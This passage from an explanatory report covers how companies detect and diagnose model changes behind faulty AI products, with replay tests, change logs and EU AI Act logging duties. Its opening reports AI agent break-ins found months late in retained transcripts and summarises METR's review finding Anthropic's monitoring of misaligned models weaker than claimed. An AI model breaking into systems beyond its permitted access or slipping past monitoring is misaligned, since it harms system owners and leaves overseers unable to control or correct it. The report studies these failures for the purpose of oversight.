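| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | More than two months | Less than three weeks | Anthropic's own discovery; the police had not noticed |
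| January break-in by an early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | About seven months | No later than 9 September | The gathering of transcripts for METR |

The owner of the affected system did not raise the alarm in any of these incidents. These are only the cases the companies eventually found, so they can't show how long a typical incident goes unnoticed or how many remain undiscovered.

The companies could find these incidents only because they still had the transcripts. With a 30-day retention period, like the one OpenAI applies to its API customers' data, the transcripts might have been deleted before anyone looked. A company that doesn't want to keep full agent runs for a year could at least keep the lists of external effects and refused actions. Those lists would be much smaller than the transcripts, though the web addresses and form fields in them can contain personal data and need masking too.

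### METR's judgement

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models are those that pursue something other than what their developers intended. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that part of the report.

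METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

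This is a serious criticism, since a reassurance based on the models' limited abilities stops holding as they improve. But readers can't examine the examples behind the criticism, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

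The incidents give METR's view some independent support. A monitoring system that worked well in the first half of 2026 would probably have caught a January break-in before August. Anthropic has added monitors since the period the review covers, so its monitoring may now be better than METR described.

Anthropic had already responded to the limited access, though not to the criticism of its monitoring. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, it announced that it was giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The team also gets company computers and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Under a separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, METR is investigating the four break-ins. It can read transcripts from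 outside the dates of the incidents and question Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information.

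## Treating a model change as a possible cause

When a product built on another developer's model starts to go wrong, the company that makes it has to work out from its own records whether the model has changed. It can't question the developer's employees or read the developer's transcripts, as METR's staff can at Anthropic. Engineers tend to consider a model change last, for some sensible reasons.

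### Why engineers suspect the model last

When users complain, a team's own code is a good first guess at the cause. l2dy's *Change Management*, a reader's notes on Google's book about site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), repeats the estimate that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. An engineer investigating a complaint therefore checks the deployment log for a recent change. But that log usually lists only what the engineer's own company released. A team that releases code every working day will always find one of its own changes shortly before the trouble began, and may stop looking there.

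Users are also easy to suspect, because their complaints are often vague and they do cause some problems. Chen and colleagues classified high-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services and attributed 14.1% to customers using the service incorrectly.

An engineer may put a complaint down to chance after asking the assistant the customer's question once and getting a good answer. If a fault affects 12% of answers, a single try will miss it 88% of the time, and five tries will all miss it more than half the time.

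A model change also leaves no component visibly broken. *The demon of the gaps*, a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, describes incidents in which no service reports an error, customers see wrong behaviour, and no obvious change coincides with the start of the problem. The post is about software divided among many teams, but a model update can produce the same symptoms. Each team checks its own part, finds it working and passes the ticket on.

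### Making the question routine

The most useful precaution is a single dated log of every change, including the provider's. It should cover changes to the company's prompts, code, feature flags and documents, as well as new model names, entries in the provider's release notes and incidents on its status page. It should also include events that alter what users ask, such as a sale or a delivery strike. Software can add some entries automatically, for example when a new model name first appears in the traces. Complaints can be hard to match even to a company's own changes, as Anthropic found in August 2025.

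Someone also has to read the log. A company can make one person responsible for how the model behaves in its product, following the provider's notices and deciding when to replay old requests. Bajaj lists alerts that reach the wrong team, or no team, as a separate type of failure. At Microsoft, teams reassigned 14.3% of the generative-AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that automatic monitors reported. Unlike customers' reports, monitors' reports usually identify the failing service.

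Complaints about answers should reach that person the same day, with the trace attached. Bajaj describes a composite case, based on several companies' experience, in which answers grew longer and the team had no alert for length. The team found out three weeks later, when somebody reviewed a backlog of support tickets. Reports from people may be more reliable than engineers expect. In Microsoft's records, 6.6% of reports from people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of reports from monitors. Support staff had probably filtered out many weak complaints before anyone opened an incident, so the share of false alarms among raw complaints would be higher.

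Every incident form can include the question "Did the model, its settings or the provider's service change in the week before this began, and how do you know?" Asking how they know matters because "no" often means that nobody has checked.

Finally, the owner needs authority to go back to an earlier snapshot or prompt based on examples alone, before the problem shows up in any chart. OpenAI launched its sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because it gave favourable measurements more weight than its testers' unease. A company could agree in advance when to revert, for instance when two reviewers independently find the same new fault in five real conversations.

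Bajaj proposes a *failure budget* that allows five weighted failures per 1,000 requests for a customer-facing product, but only one for a system used for decisions such as credit. A critical failure counts three times as much as a medium one. Such a budget is useful for familiar failures, but it leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has noticed. The arithmetic also needs checking, because Bajaj's example has five weighted failures in 100,000 credit requests using up 50% of the budget, while the formula gives 5%.

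Before rolling back, engineers should save the exact configuration and a sample of the model's answers, because they will need both to find the cause. An improvement after the rollback doesn't prove that the model change caused the problem, because some incidents clear up by themselves, as 19.7% of the generative-AI incidents in Microsoft's study did.

### Vouchers that the shop didn't offer

Here is another invented incident at the shop with the refund assistant. On Monday 30 November, support staff report that for several days the assistant has been promising vouchers to customers whose orders are late. The shop doesn't offer vouchers. Its change log contains four candidates:

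| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 November | Half the customers get prompt version 19, which adds "if an order is late, put it right" | Shop |
| Tuesday 24 November | The floating name "helper" starts to return helper-1124 instead of helper-0901 | Provider |
| Wednesday 25 November | A delivery strike begins | Outside event |
| Thursday 26 November | A new harness build condenses long conversations sooner | Shop |

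The harness build is the most recent change, so many engineers would start by undoing it. The shop replays stored requests instead.

Engineers draw 40 conversations about late orders at random from the days since 26 November, 20 from each prompt group. They include conversations that went well because a request that failed once will often succeed the next time even if nothing has changed, so almost any change would appear to help if they sampled only failures. The replay uses the recorded results of each order lookup and never calls the live tools, so the facts stay constant and no test can issue a real refund. Engineers run each conversation ten times in each configuration, and the person who labels the answers doesn't know which configuration produced them.

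The third test uses a short script to send the conversation, the refund policy and the order record directly to the provider's API, without the shop's system prompt or its code that condenses conversations.

| Test | Answers that promise a voucher | What this rules out | What a different result would have suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 48 of 400 (12%) | A few unlucky answers | Near zero: chance, or a condition that the replay doesn't reproduce, such as one bad server |
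| Older snapshot, everything else the same | 8 of 400 (2%) | The prompt, the harness or the strike as a sufficient cause | Still 12%: the new snapshot isn't needed to produce the fault |
| New snapshot without the harness | 12 of 400 (3%) | The new snapshot as a sufficient cause | 12%: the new snapshot produces the fault alone |
| Current system, split by prompt version | 4 of 200 (2%) with version 18; 44 of 200 (22%) with version 19 | The new harness build and new snapshot together as a sufficient cause | Equal rates: split by another field, such as region or conversation length |

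The two groups of customers might differ, so the engineers rerun the 20 conversations from the version 18 group with version 19 of the prompt. Now 42 of 200 answers (21%) promise a voucher. The remaining explanation is the combination of the new prompt and the new snapshot. The old model responded to "put it right" with an apology, and the new one responds with compensation. The strike multiplied the number of late orders, which made the fault more visible.

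The shop can request helper-0901 by name that afternoon and rewrite the instruction later in the week. If it had asked only whether the model or the prompt was to blame, it would have found neither cause.

Running the same conversation ten times gives less information than running ten different ones. If each conversation has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same conversation is ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

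total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same conversation, 400 answers give about as much information as 108 independent ones. The fall from 12% to 2% would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but to detect a smaller difference, the shop would do better to add conversations than runs.

If the older snapshot had also given 12%, the provider could still have caused the problem, because both snapshots may run on the same serving stack and a fault there could affect both. The shop could test this by sending the same requests to another region, or to another cloud service that offers the model.

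### When the old snapshot is gone

Without helper-0901, the shop couldn't run the second test. The change log would still help, because the changes didn't all happen on the same day. From 20 to 23 November, half the customers had the new prompt with the old model. If the shop kept those conversations, it could count the vouchers in them. Six vouchers in 300 conversations about late orders, or 2%, would suggest that the new prompt was harmless until the model changed. This is weaker evidence than a replay, since the strike hadn't started and customers may have been asking about different kinds of delay.

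Old answers to fixed probes are better evidence, because the prompts are identical and the shop can keep several answers to each. Whichever old answers the shop uses, it should mix them with new ones and have the same reviewers label them all with the dates hidden.

The shop can host a small open model, keep it frozen, and use it as a control by running October's and November's requests through it. If the control also does worse on November's requests, the requests have probably become harder. If the control does equally well on both months' requests but the product has got worse, harder requests are unlikely to be the cause.

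The best time to collect the evidence is before the provider removes the snapshot. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on a permanent set of requests as well as a fresh set that reflects new kinds of use. They also define a simple measure of drift between one version and the next:

D = the probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same request

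An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. Abbas and colleagues point out that a high value isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct mistakes, but it shows which requests to inspect.

Random sampling makes D greater than zero even if nothing has changed, so a company should first measure it between two runs of the same version. If those runs differ on 6% of requests and the old and new versions differ on 15%, the update probably accounts for much of the difference between versions. D also depends on the choice of categories. If the shop had filed promises of vouchers under "answering", D would not have reflected the incident. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms.

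### Evidence from incident records

Generative-AI incidents at Microsoft took longer to bring under control than other incidents, an average of 1.12 time units compared with 0.65 (the company doesn't disclose the actual durations). This was true for every kind of remedy. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of diagnosis, because an unexpected answer can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse.

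Engineers usually stopped the harm without fixing the underlying code. Bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%, while rollbacks resolved 15.2%. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner, though guides probably exist mainly for familiar problems.

A second Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs models. Monitors detected about 74% of them, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study. The higher rate may not mean that detection has improved, because at least 155 of the 156 incidents returned an error code, and conventional monitoring finds such failures most easily. The study therefore contains almost no evidence about wrong answers that arrive with code 200.

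We can't tell from either study how often a model change causes an incident. Chen and colleagues sorted root causes into infrastructure, configuration, code, customers' usage and operators' errors, with no separate category for a new model version. Both studies also gave each incident only one cause. When there were several, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Under that rule, the voucher incident would have counted as a prompt fault or a model fault depending on which the summary mentioned first.

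A company can avoid this loss by keeping its own records. O'Reilly's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's book, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the steps to prevent a repeat. One main goal of a postmortem is to understand all the contributing causes. In *SRE book notes*, bitmaybewise summarises the chapter's advice to decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem and to write each one *blamelessly*, assuming that everyone involved had good intentions.

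*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's later workbook, reports that blameless postmortems have made the company's systems more reliable. This conclusion is based on Google's own experience, without a comparison group. *Postmortem Culture* also advises starting with a very basic procedure and adjusting it, which a small team could manage.

Blameless reviews are especially useful when a model is involved. An engineer who expects to be punished for a vague prompt has a strong incentive to write that the model behaved unpredictably and investigate no further, because nobody on the team has to defend a rented model.

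### When the model is the wrong suspect

The best argument against routinely suspecting the model is that a team may be tempted to roll it back and leave the other causes in place. The voucher incident required a new model, an ambiguous instruction and an assistant that could make promises without any check. A shop that only went back to the old snapshot would face the same problem at the next update. Vinay writes that when a prompt is ambiguous, the model's output follows one interpretation with no request for clarification, and people mistake the result for bad reasoning. He regards most such breakdowns as failures of the whole system. Bajaj sorts failures by the team that owns the faulty layer so that companies don't treat them all as model problems.

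Bugs in the software that runs a model can also change its behavior. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of two widely used programs for running models, in which misuse of an interface caused about 40% of bugs, more than any other cause. It also cites a study of 929 bugs in five serving engines, in which more than 35% of the bugs caused wrong outputs, hangs or other trouble without a crash. This matters for a company that hosts an open model, because it may update the serving engine every few weeks, while the stored weights don't change unless somebody replaces them.

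Other complaints arise because tasks have become harder or users expect more, and looking for a model change can't resolve them. If a support team moves its easy questions to a help page, the assistant is left with the difficult ones. Its failure rate then rises, even though it handles each kind of question as well as before.

False alarms take up engineers' time, too. Suppose the first two replays take an hour, and overlooking a real model change wastes 20 hours. Running the replays for every incident then saves time only if more than one incident in 20 involves a model change. No published study gives that proportion, so a company would have to learn it from its own postmortems. Checking the log for a new model name takes a minute, so it is worthwhile even if very few incidents involve a model change. The replays can wait until the name has changed, or until several customers describe the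 same new fault and the company's own changes don't explain it.

### Logging and reporting duties in the European Union

The law will require some companies to keep records of this kind. The main monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and to AI in certain regulated products. They would not normally apply to the shop's refund assistant. Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever puts the finished system on the market under its own name, so a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is the provider of that tool.

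| Duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system must be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
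| Serious-incident reporting (Article 73) | The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident; the limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, including those on logging, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

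The dates for monitoring and incident reporting are less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 for one group of regulated products. The amendment postpones only parts of Chapter III, and these duties are in Chapter IX. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting.

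The bank's reading seems right. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk is itself in the postponed part, so the two duties have no systems to apply to yet. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

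Because of that exemption, a model update also raises the legal question of whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change of design. The amendment's explanatory notes don't settle this. A company that relies on the exemption would want a dated change log and test results from before and after each update in case a regulator asks.

Rollbacks also need care, because Article 73 says a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the causes. Saving the full configuration and running the replays on a copy should keep most investigations within that rule, and the provider can inform the authorities before it changes anything else.

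Official guidance is still incomplete. The original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early-warning system for authorities. Latvijas Banka still lists that guidance as a draft.

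For now, most companies have lighter duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the main new obligations since 2 August 2026 concern transparency, such as telling users about AI and marking AI-generated content. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because those reports don't go to customers, a customer who suspects a model has changed still has to rely on its own tests and the provider's notices.
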